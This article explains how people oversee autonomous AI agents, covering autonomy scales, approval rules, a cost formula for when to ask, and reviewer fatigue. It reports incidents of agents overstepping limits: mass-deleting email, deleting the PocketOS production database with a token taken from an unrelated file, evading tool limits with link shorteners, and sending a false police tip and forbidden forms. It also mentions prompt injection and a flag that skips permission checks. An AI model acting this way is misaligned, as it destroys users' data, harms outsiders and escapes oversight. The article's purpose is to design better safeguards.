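# How much human oversight an autonomous AI agent needs, and what it means for one to run unmonitored

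## AI agents, levels of autonomy and kinds of human oversight

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal someone gave it. A chatbot can give advice about an overflowing inbox, while an agent with access to the mailbox can archive and delete the messages. Developers sell agents that write and test software, browse the web, file expense claims and run business workflows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents.

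Human oversight of an agent is what people do to keep its actions acceptable. They approve some actions in advance, watch others as they happen, stop the agent when it goes wrong and read the record afterwards. All of this takes attention, which the agent was meant to save, so someone has to decide where to direct it.

Researchers and companies don't agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set two company definitions side by side: OpenAI's stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, Anthropic's that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The definition above is loose enough for both. Words like "choose" are shorthand for computation here, and "autonomy" means automation without a person's involvement, with no suggestion of a will of its own. (Incident databases and reporting rules attach their own definitions to the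 word.)

### One task, from instruction to result

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A request like hers works in much the same way with any agent.

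Her sentence goes first to the harness, the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. The harness combines the sentence with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it all to the model. The model's reply may contain written reasoning and then a tool call, which is a request for one action outside the model. One of the calls in Yue's screenshots was a command to search the inbox for up to 20 messages. The model can't run the call itself, so the harness checks it against the agent's permissions and either runs it or holds it. The harness then adds the mail service's response to the conversation as text, and the model uses it to produce the next call. The loop runs until the model gives a final answer or someone stops it. The full sequence of reasoning and actions on the task is called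 the trajectory.

A person can oversee the agent at every stage. Before the run, whoever connects the mailbox decides whether the agent gets a tool that deletes mail or only one that reads it. If the agent drafts a plan, the user can read and amend it before the agent acts. When the model requests a deletion, the harness can hold the request until the user answers. While the commands run, someone can watch and interrupt. Afterwards, someone can read what the agent did and restore deleted messages if the mail service keeps them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) classifies oversight by component rather than by stage, treating the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs each as a source of capability and a possible point of oversight. The components all matter, because a well-trained model doesn't make up for a tool that permits too much.

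Yue's setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it made the conversation long enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier conversation with a summary to save space. By her account, the summary lost her instruction to wait. The agent then began trashing everything from before 15 February that was not on its keep list. She sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

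Her rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so it didn't affect the agent's ability to delete mail. An agent's access is what it is technically able to reach or change, whatever its instructions say. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that a limit a user states in conversation can be lost when compaction removes the message. It says a user who wants a hard guarantee should write a deny rule, which the harness enforces. An instruction to wait likewise depends on the agent following it, unless the harness holds the action.

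### Approval, monitoring, logging and intervention

An action that requires approval does not happen until an approver agrees to it. If the approver is a person, there is a human in the loop. An auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking each time.

Monitoring means examining what an agent does while it does it. A person who watches an agent that acts without waiting for approval, and who can intervene, is on the loop. Software does much of the monitoring because agents act faster than people read. A software monitor, often another AI model, examines the agent's actions or reasoning and raises an alert or blocks an action. Chain-of-thought monitoring reads the reasoning the agent writes out as it works. When no person approves or watches while the agent acts, the human is out of the loop, even if a software monitor is running.

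Logging means storing instructions, actions, approvals and results so that people can read them later. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Logging doesn't stop an agent from acting, but without a log nobody can tell afterwards what the agent did or who allowed it.

Intervention is anything a person does to change the course of a run, such as correcting the agent, pausing it, cutting its access or shutting it down. Some forms take effect faster than others. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call at once, while a correction that the user types and sends reaches the model only after the calls in progress have finished. An agent that is deleting files could delete more of them during that delay.

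Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on the action and the moment. The same user may be in the loop for an agent's deletions, on the loop for searches they watch scroll past, and out of the loop during lunch. Yue meant to be in the loop, but for three minutes she could see what the agent was doing and couldn't change it. She had less control than someone on the loop, who must be able to intervene.

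### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties can instruct an agent and set its limits. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work and gives it access, and the user gives it the task. One person often fills two of these roles, as Yue did when she connected her own mailbox and then wrote the request.

When a company uses Claude Code, the developer, the company and the employee each control part of what the agent does. Anthropic, the developer, trains the model, chooses the permission setting in which a session starts, and has the harness insert text into the conversation. If the agent adds a co-author line to every commit (a saved change to the code), it may be following an instruction from Anthropic. The company, as deployer, can have its administrators forbid the least supervised settings for every employee. The employee writes the task, keeps a file of standing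 project instructions and picks a setting from those the company allows. Knowing that the user didn't ask for an unwelcome action may therefore settle very little, because it also matters whose instruction the agent followed and who gave it the access.

Text that comes from none of the three can also steer an agent. An email in the inbox might contain an order to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply. This is called prompt injection, and the risk grows as the agent reads more outside material and has more tools.

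*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. An agent that hands part of its work to a second agent becomes the second agent's user. The second agent may then seek its user's approval at each important step with no person in the loop.

### Five levels, five roles for the user

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea machines from a distance, and counts the levels of driving automation among their descendants. For AI agents, several later works adopt the scale of Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as how far an agent's designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement. They name each level after what the user still does. To show that the level can change while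 everything else stays the same, they describe five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and computer, all given the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At Level 1, the user is an operator and does all the planning. The agent offers search terms, summarises a page on request or completes a line of code. It may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the user approves. For example, a person going through their inbox might occasionally ask the agent what a long thread is about. This level suits high-stakes expert work. The difficulty in designing such an agent is deciding where planning begins, because even a summary involves small choices. The agent has to detect which choices depend on the user's preferences and pause when it reaches them.

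A Level 2 user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user rewrites it, and the two divide the tasks and work in parallel. The agent completes its share alone, but the user sees its progress and can take over any task at any time. Feng and colleagues leave open how the handover should work, such as what an agent should do when the user wants to take over halfway through a step. They also expect users to need practice to delegate well.

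At Level 3 the agent takes the lead and the user becomes a consultant. The agent plans and works over long stretches, and turns to the user for expertise, preferences and direction. The user can comment, pause the run and request changes, but may be unable to edit the output directly or take control. Timing matters a great deal because an agent that consults too late has already built on a wrong assumption, and one late comment can force a cascade of revisions. How the agent should handle that cascade is an unsolved design question.

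The Level 4 user is an approver. The agent returns to the user only when it needs a password, reaches a dead end, or is about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues use the format of a report to show how this differs from Level 3. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the document, whereas a Level 4 agent chooses bullet points and asks the user to approve them. The user can list in advance the actions that require approval. For other actions, approval depends on the agent recognising that they are consequential, and Feng and colleagues doubt that it can do so reliably. They also ask how to keep a disengaged user from approving everything, and whether a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with the user's, could exploit that disengagement to gain more autonomy.

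At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent makes every decision, and when something blocks it, it tries again or finds a way around. The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot advise the agent. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes cannot reach the outside world, and for material so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse. Designers still have to provide the off-switch and the monitoring that shows the user when to press it. The switch also needs to be within reach, since Yue's only switch was in another room and she had to run to her computer.

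Level 5, the top of the scale, does not specify whether the observer is watching, which matters a great deal for oversight. An observer watching the screen is on the loop in a weak sense, able to intervene only by switching the agent off, while one who has gone home is out of the loop. Both count as Level 5 because the scale describes what the agent's design lets the user do, not whether anyone is doing it. Later versions make the level even less clear. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five levels, but its Level 5 human "monitors and can intervene". Anyone who describes an agent as Level 5 should also state whether a person could redirect it and whether a person was watching.

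### Autonomy is a setting, capability is not

Feng and colleagues argue chiefly that a developer chooses an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. No one has to supervise an agent less because its model is better. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

Their argument is conceptual and rests on the worked example, not an experiment, but commercial products support it reasonably well. Claude Code has a Manual mode, in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or access the network. Another mode, bypassPermissions, removes the prompts and safety checks so that tool calls run immediately. The model and tools can be the same in both modes.

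Manual mode sits near Level 2. The agent does too much of the planning for Level 1, but the user approves nearly all of its actions and can redirect the work at any moment, which is more involvement than Level 4 describes. Bypass mode is close to Level 5, except that a user at the keyboard can still interrupt and give new directions, and a few drastic commands, such as deleting the user's home directory, still bring up a prompt. If nobody answers within two minutes, the harness refuses the command and the agent carries on with the rest of its work, a rule evidently written for unattended sessions. Users can turn off this safeguard by setting an environment variable whose name includes EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines.

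The separation is less clear when the model decides when to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations rather than assume, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This part of an agent's autonomy is a tendency produced by training. The developer can shift it, but a deployer can't set it exactly or rely on it in a particular case.

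The method that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy has a related problem. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement, then increases involvement until the agent passes a chosen threshold. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. An agent whose harness makes it stop for approval would fail the first round, as it should. But an agent that prefers to consult users and can succeed when nobody answers would be rated Level 5. For such an agent, the test again measures capability, because it measures how much help the agent needs.

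### What the agent can reach, and whether anyone can undo it

Who must authorise an action is a separate question from what the action can affect. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which in practice depends largely on the agent's tools. They give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, which has low agency but high autonomy. Safin and Balta, of the German research institute fortiss, turn agency into a second scale that roughly combines an agent's access with how hard its actions are to reverse.

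At the first level, the agent only reasons over text that a person supplies. The second level adds safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form, and the third adds reading from outside sources. At the fourth, the agent writes to outside systems in ways that are easy to reverse: drafts, pending records and editable fields. At the fifth, it takes actions that are hard to undo, such as making payments, filing final submissions or changing authoritative records. Reversibility in this scheme depends on the action, not on whether a person approved it, so an approved payment is still hard to recall and an unapproved draft is still easy to change.

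Using both scales distinguishes agents that a single scale would group together. A system that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard is highly autonomous but changes no official record. A system that files procurement documents on its own, writing to the official register at each step, is just as autonomous and can do lasting damage. A powerful tool that updates records only when an official triggers each step has broad reach but almost no autonomy.

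OpenAI builds the distinction into Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two independent controls. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. A user can set the policy to "never" under any sandbox mode. An agent that never asks may therefore be limited to reading files, if the sandbox is read-only, or be able to do whatever the user's account can do, if the sandbox is off. Both setups are Level 5 on Feng's scale, but hardly anyone would supervise them the same way.

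Safin and Balta argue that the two dimensions, though separate, constrain each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so a deployer who raises autonomy should reduce what the agent can access, and one who needs broad access should restore human oversight at the consequential steps. They give no measurements and describe the curves in their diagram as a qualitative aid. Engineers at Anthropic draw a similar conclusion from experience. They split the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do, and report that better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood while the possible damage keeps growing with capability and access. Access that could take down an internal Anthropic service had become routine, though they would have refused to grant it a year earlier. If the same is true elsewhere, a falling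 error rate is by itself a poor reason to relax the limits on access.

Developers can also limit an agent's reach without removing any of its tools. In one method, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent writes to a draft or pending layer, and a separate step makes the change official. An agent managing an inbox would move messages to a folder that the user empties later, instead of deleting them itself. If it misread its instructions, it would misplace messages but not delete them.

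Their ratings show how much judgement it takes to decide whether an action is reversible. In one of their examples, a public organisation's agent classifies incoming documents and emails each to the responsible office. They rate sending the email as easy to reverse, because the person who receives a misdirected item will notice. That is reasonable between colleagues, but the agent may use the same tool to email members of the public, and an email sent to one of them with someone else's case file attached can't be recalled.

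### What a single level hides

A level of autonomy describes an agent as a whole, but permissions usually apply to individual actions. In Anthropic's desktop and web apps, for example, a user can let Claude read a calendar at any time but still require approval before it sends an invitation. Claude's level of autonomy then depends on the action.

Claude Code's accept-edits mode combines autonomy and oversight in an odd way. The agent can change files in the working folder and run common file commands, including rm, which deletes files, without asking. It still needs human approval for most other commands.

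| Action in accept-edits mode | Must a person agree first? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the working folder | No | Yes, from a snapshot |
| Delete a file there with rm | No | Not reliably |
| Send an email from the command line | Yes | No |
| Delete the user's home directory | Yes | Only from a backup |

The second row matters most because the agent can delete, without asking, a file that may exist nowhere else, yet it must ask before sending an email. A user would be unwise to count on the snapshot to recover the file, since Anthropic describes it as something the harness saves before an edit, and rm is a shell command. On Feng's scale, this is an approver's agent for the email and an observer's agent for the file. Averaging the two into a Level 4 would hide the deletion, which is the action that needs attention.

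The level can also shift from one item to the next. In the document-sorting system that Safin and Balta describe, staff at first had to approve each dispatch. As the classifier improved, the organisation dropped that step and sent only low-confidence items to a person. The system now runs at Level 5 when confidence is high and Level 4 when low, so the amount of human oversight depends on how well the classifier's confidence tracks its mistakes.

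Some designers now let one agent have different levels of autonomy in different situations. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) presents a prototype for mine dispatching with three settings, in which the agent suggests, acts after approval, or acts alone within a set of reversible actions. The operator chooses a setting for each agent in each class of situation. Safety-critical and irreversible actions go to a human dispatcher, but in the prototype only the configuration guarantees this. The independent layer of safety rules so far exists only in the reference design. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) also lets the same actor hold different levels depending on the task, the context and the rules of the collaboration.

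Scales based on the user's role also don't describe oversight by software well. In the newest versions of Claude Code, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews many of the actions the user would otherwise have to approve and blocks those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts prompting the user for approval again. None of Feng's five roles describes a user who reviews only a few actions while a second model monitors many of the others.

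The same level number can mean different things on different scales. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent at level A1 may analyse and recommend but cannot itself cause any consequential effect. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an A1 agent executes tasks when a person calls on it. People can also interpret a single scale differently. Staufer and colleagues limited their index to agents that perform most tasks independently and rely on a person for critical decisions. They equated this with Feng's Level 2, where user and agent plan and work together, but the description fits Level 4 better, even though Feng co-wrote the index. Deployers often cannot settle such questions from public documents, because 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries had no public information behind them.

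## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Harnesses grant permissions action by action, so whoever sets up an agent has to decide which actions need a person's approval. The first step is to list everything the agent's access allows it to do, whatever its task is, because an agent that can run shell commands can also use any password or key it finds on the machine. A company that wants its agent only to answer customers' emails may still have to list "delete the customer database" if the agent can open a file containing the key to that database.

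The deployer then rates each action on how likely the agent is to get it wrong, how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it affects people outside the organisation. An action can be a mistake even when it runs as the agent intended, such as deleting a folder the user wanted to keep. Most undo features have a time limit, so an action is reversible only if someone will notice the mistake in time. The deployer rates effects on outsiders separately because outsiders can't see the agent's plan or object to it beforehand.

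Repeated actions need to be rated by the loss of the whole batch, because one misunderstanding can spoil all of them. Deleting one old email does little harm, but the agent in Summer Yue's inbox deleted many in a row after losing a single instruction. Asking one question before a batch starts takes little time.

With the ratings done, the deployer picks one of four treatments for each action.

| Treatment | When it fits | Example |
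|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Mistakes are costly or lasting, and a person could spot them in the request | Sending a contract to a client |
| Review after | Someone can undo a mistake and will see it in time | Editing a document that keeps old versions |
| Escalation on a trigger | The action is routine, with occasional exceptions | Issuing refunds, with a person deciding any above $100 |
| No review | Mistakes are cheap | Searching a public website |

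Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority offers a starting list of triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and limits the user has set. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite the list in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities. A deployer can write most of these triggers into the harness in advance. Outlier behaviour is harder because a person or a software monitor has to recognise that the agent is doing something unusual.

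Products also differ in what they let the approver do. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer edit a tool call as well as approve or reject it, which helps when an email is fine except for one wrong figure.

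### A rule for when to ask

A short calculation can replace some of the guesswork. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and L the loss if it is. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p × L. If a person reviews it first and catches a share r of the wrong actions, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L. Asking has its own cost, c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay to the work. It pays to ask when

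p(1 − r)L + c < pL,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c.

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the loss that asking causes. If someone can undo a mistake, L is only the effort of undoing it. The rule assumes that reviewers never reject a good action. If they sometimes do, c should include the loss from those rejections.

The idea of asking a person only when the question is worth the interruption is much older than today's agents. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research developed it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using a program called LookOut that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and went ahead with the scheduling if it was high. Horvitz derived the two thresholds between these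 responses from the value of each response when the user wanted the meeting and when they didn't.

LookOut's question was about what the user wanted, and users can usually answer that. A person approving an agent's action often has to judge something less familiar, such as a shell command or a change to someone else's code, and can get it wrong.

### Three actions with numbers

With illustrative figures throughout, suppose r is 0.6 and c is $1, about a minute and a half of work at $40 an hour. The third action deletes a production volume, a storage disk that holds a live service's data.

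| Action | p | L | Loss that asking prevents, r = 0.6 | Loss that asking prevents, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a test file | 0.02 | $50 | $0.60: don't ask | $0.10: don't ask |
| Email a customer | 0.01 | $300 | $1.80: ask | $0.30: don't ask |
| Delete a production volume | 0.002 | $200,000 | $240: ask | $40: ask |

The agent makes mistakes with the test file ten times as often as with the volume, but only the volume needs a person's approval. A deployer who required approval where the agent makes the most mistakes would therefore require it for the wrong action.

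For the email, the answer depends on the reviewer. Out of 1,000 emails, ten are wrong and would cost $3,000 in all. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.6 stops six of them, which saves $1,800 for $1,000 of reviewing. If the catch rate drops to 0.1, the reviewer stops one and saves $300 for the same $1,000. The break-even catch rate is one in three. (The next section looks at how often real reviewers catch mistakes.)

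When the answer changes to "don't ask", bad emails still go out. The change means only that this approval step is a poor way to stop them. The harness could instead restrict the agent to the address on the customer's own ticket, or a program could check attachments for other customers' names. The deployer could also try to raise r by showing the reviewer the recipient and the attachment instead of a block of code.

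Asking too often can lower r, because people get used to the prompts and approve without looking. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both described this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to induce the fatigue on purpose. A needless prompt therefore costs more than a dollar. If prompts about test files made a reviewer careless enough to lower the catch rate for volumes from 0.6 to 0.5, the expected loss from each volume deletion would rise by $40.

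### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody has a reliable error rate for a new agent on an unfamiliar system, but the deployer can sometimes decide without one. Rearranging the rule gives the error rate below which asking stops being worthwhile, c/(rL). For the production volume, that threshold is one mistake in 120,000 deletions. No deployer could seriously claim to know that an agent is that reliable, so the agent should ask. For the email, the threshold is one in 180, which is close enough to plausible error rates that the deployer has to measure the agent's actual rate. Even a measured rate is little help in predicting whether the agent will resist prompt injection, since an agent that has handled thousands of harmless emails may still obey the first malicious one.

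Very large losses cause a different problem. Under the rule, one loss of $200,000 counts the same as 4,000 losses of $50, but a small company might absorb the small losses over several years and go bankrupt from the big one. Even with approval, a catch rate of 0.6 leaves the volume deletion with an expected loss of $160. Asking costs another dollar, so the deletion would have to be worth about $161 to the company to justify allowing it, and routine tidying-up isn't worth that. It would be better to take away the agent's ability to delete production volumes, or to make the deletion reversible.

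The rule also fails when the person filling in L counts only their own losses. If an agent emails one customer's file to another, the deployer may only have to apologize, while the customer whose file was sent may lose their privacy. The deployer ought to include everyone's losses, but some are hard to price, and some, such as the harm from a false accusation, have no sensible dollar figure. The people who would bear these losses also never agreed to the risk. If an action could do lasting harm to outsiders, it should require approval regardless of the result of the multiplication.

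### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.

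To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens gave full control of the account, including the power to delete anything in it. One command deleted the volume and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The newest separate backup was three months old. When customers arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday morning, the firms had no record of them.

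When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. (Git is a program for managing versions of code.) The instruction doesn't literally cover a call to a hosting company, though its purpose is clear enough. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". The agent's access allowed the deletion, and Railway's interface carried it out without asking for confirmation.

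With the illustrative numbers above, the rule requires approval by a wide margin. But the rule only works if whoever applies it knows which action they are rating. In its reply, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, though this is weak evidence of why it acted. If it had rated the deletion on that guess, it would have treated it like the test file and gone ahead. A reviewer might not have done much better, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A prompt from Railway would have been more useful, because it could have named the volume and the live service using it.

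Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the volume's name, probably doesn't meet this requirement, since an agent with that token could look up the name. His other suggestions, a text message or an email to a person, would work as long as the agent can't read the person's messages.

Railway chose a different remedy. Its web dashboard had always allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while deletions requested by software took effect at once. After the incident, the company extended the 48 hours to software requests, so that, as Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) puts it, "an overeager agent" can't wipe out data in one step. This lowers L. If undoing a mistaken deletion costs $400 in lost business, the loss that asking prevents drops from $240 to 48 cents, and approval is no longer worth a dollar. The calculation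 holds only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. Crane noticed within ten minutes, but a deletion on a Friday afternoon that nobody saw until Monday would be permanent.

Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that PocketOS has all its data back. PocketOS could not have counted on this, since Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. During that time, the rental firms, which had chosen neither the agent nor the token, rebuilt their bookings by hand.

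### A false police tip and a forbidden form

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had taken unintended actions during tests and internal work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, accessing data that required a token or a fee, using link shorteners to evade limits in a web-reading tool, and "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

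One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report. Anthropic had given a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

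Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data, or sending anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic writes. A list of forbidden actions always has gaps like this. Requiring approval for every submission to an outside site would have stopped the tip. The reviewer's decision would have been easy, because anyone running the test knew the model had never been on a street in Philadelphia.

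Asking a person to approve each form would still have been a strange way to run an automated test. A search box is harmless, but no tester wants real organisations to receive invented messages, so p is close to 1 for forms that send them. The harness should block an action that is almost always wrong instead of asking about it. Copies of the webpages on a closed network would have let the model practise without contacting anyone.

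Review after the fact was too slow here. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. Police learned of it on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), or on 8 October according to Anthropic. The department called the delay unacceptable. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that no detective wasted time on the tip, but only because a spam filter caught it.

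In the other case, Anthropic's agents submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to, according to Riley Cross's *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (2026). This may be the incident in Cross's earlier article, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026), in which agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load.

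Requiring approval before the agent submitted the form would have let a person enforce the instruction. But if the form was the visa application, a reviewer who expected a practice site could easily have approved a real one that looked the same, so the approval prompt would have had to show the web address prominently. Checking when the agent first tries to leave the practice site is more dependable, because the harness can compare addresses without having to evaluate the form.

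Anthropic's response relied on restricting access more than on requiring approval. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case in the report when the company tested them, which is encouraging, but how they will perform on unseen cases is still unknown.

### How much approval is enough

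Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors at the AI company Hugging Face take the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risk to people increases as they give up more control to an agent, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. A flat limit has some merit because the deployer who estimates p, r and L often wants fewer prompts, and can usually find numbers that justify removing another one.

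However, a limit on autonomy alone would not have addressed much of what went wrong at PocketOS. Crane was using a coding assistant for a routine job, and the damage came from a token with far too much authority. The limit could also restrict agents that people already supervise closely. Mitchell and her co-authors rank systems by how much of a program's course the model controls, with a model that writes and runs new code at the top. Taken by itself, that description fits a coding agent that needs a person's approval for every command. Their case is strongest for actions like the volume deletion, where the rule requires approval even if the reviewer is careless.

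Bengio and colleagues would loosen approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They don't say how much evidence is enough, but the rule gives an estimate. If reviewers have checked n actions of one kind and stopped none, the chance that they will stop the next one is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence (the statistical "rule of three"). That chance is p × r, so the deployer can drop the approval step once n exceeds 3L/c. This takes 150 clean reviews for the test file, 900 for the customer email and 600,000 for the production volume. A busy company could collect enough email reviews in a few months, but no company will delete enough production volumes for an agent to earn autonomy over them this way.

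A clean record is also ambiguous. If a reviewer approves 900 emails in a row, the agent may be very good or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The approval step isn't worth its cost in either case, but the emails are safe to send without it only if the agent is good. The deployer can find out which is true by having someone else carefully check a sample of the approved emails, or by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. After changing the model or adding a tool, the deployer needs a new record, because the old one describes a different agent.

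Anthropic argued in April 2026 that people can keep control without approving every step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent presents its intended actions, and the user edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts. Anthropic says users tend to want a say in the strategy more than in each step. It has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but for long tasks, approving one plan does cost less than approving each step. Forty prompts at a dollar each cost $40, while reading one plan might cost $5.

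Plan approval can't catch an action that isn't in the plan. A plan for the PocketOS job would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, since the agent turned to deletion only after it met the mismatch. Anthropic points out that users can still intervene while the agent works, but nine seconds leaves little time to do so. A deployer who relies on plans should therefore also have the harness hold any consequential action outside the plan for approval. A good trigger is the use of a credential that nobody issued for the task. This trigger would have applied at PocketOS. It would also have applied in a case from Anthropic's disclosure, described in Bot Mutiny, in which Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

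The hold must also actually stop the agent. Crane notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its Plan Mode. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

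## Whether people who approve an agent's actions catch its mistakes

An approval step prevents only the mistakes that the approver catches. A company that sells agents can easily count how often its users click "approve", but the count doesn't show how many of those approvals were errors. The most quoted number on the subject, that users approve 93% of an agent's requests, comes from such a count. To measure how often approvers catch mistakes, researchers need to know which actions were bad, and usually they have to plant the bad ones themselves.

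### Where the 93% comes from

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber attributes the figure to Anthropic's data on permission prompts in Claude Code, and concludes that approval has become "a formality that users power through". It also quotes a passage on approval fatigue from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That page introduces auto mode as a replacement for most prompts, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe them as a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a higher rate, 97%, but doesn't compare the two figures. The rate may have risen because users became less careful, or because different commands now bring up a prompt.

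A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. Suppose one request in 100 is bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. Real users also refuse some harmless requests, perhaps because they would rather do the job another way, and a few such refusals can hide the one-point difference.

Reviewers agree only moderately on which agent actions are too risky to run automatically. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers' labels for 125 actions scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

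Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People evidently read some of what an agent shows them. But rejecting a plan can mean asking for a different one, so the difference doesn't show how many commands users should have refused.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions. On its public API, which other companies use to run agents on Anthropic's models, it could see only individual tool calls, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading it.

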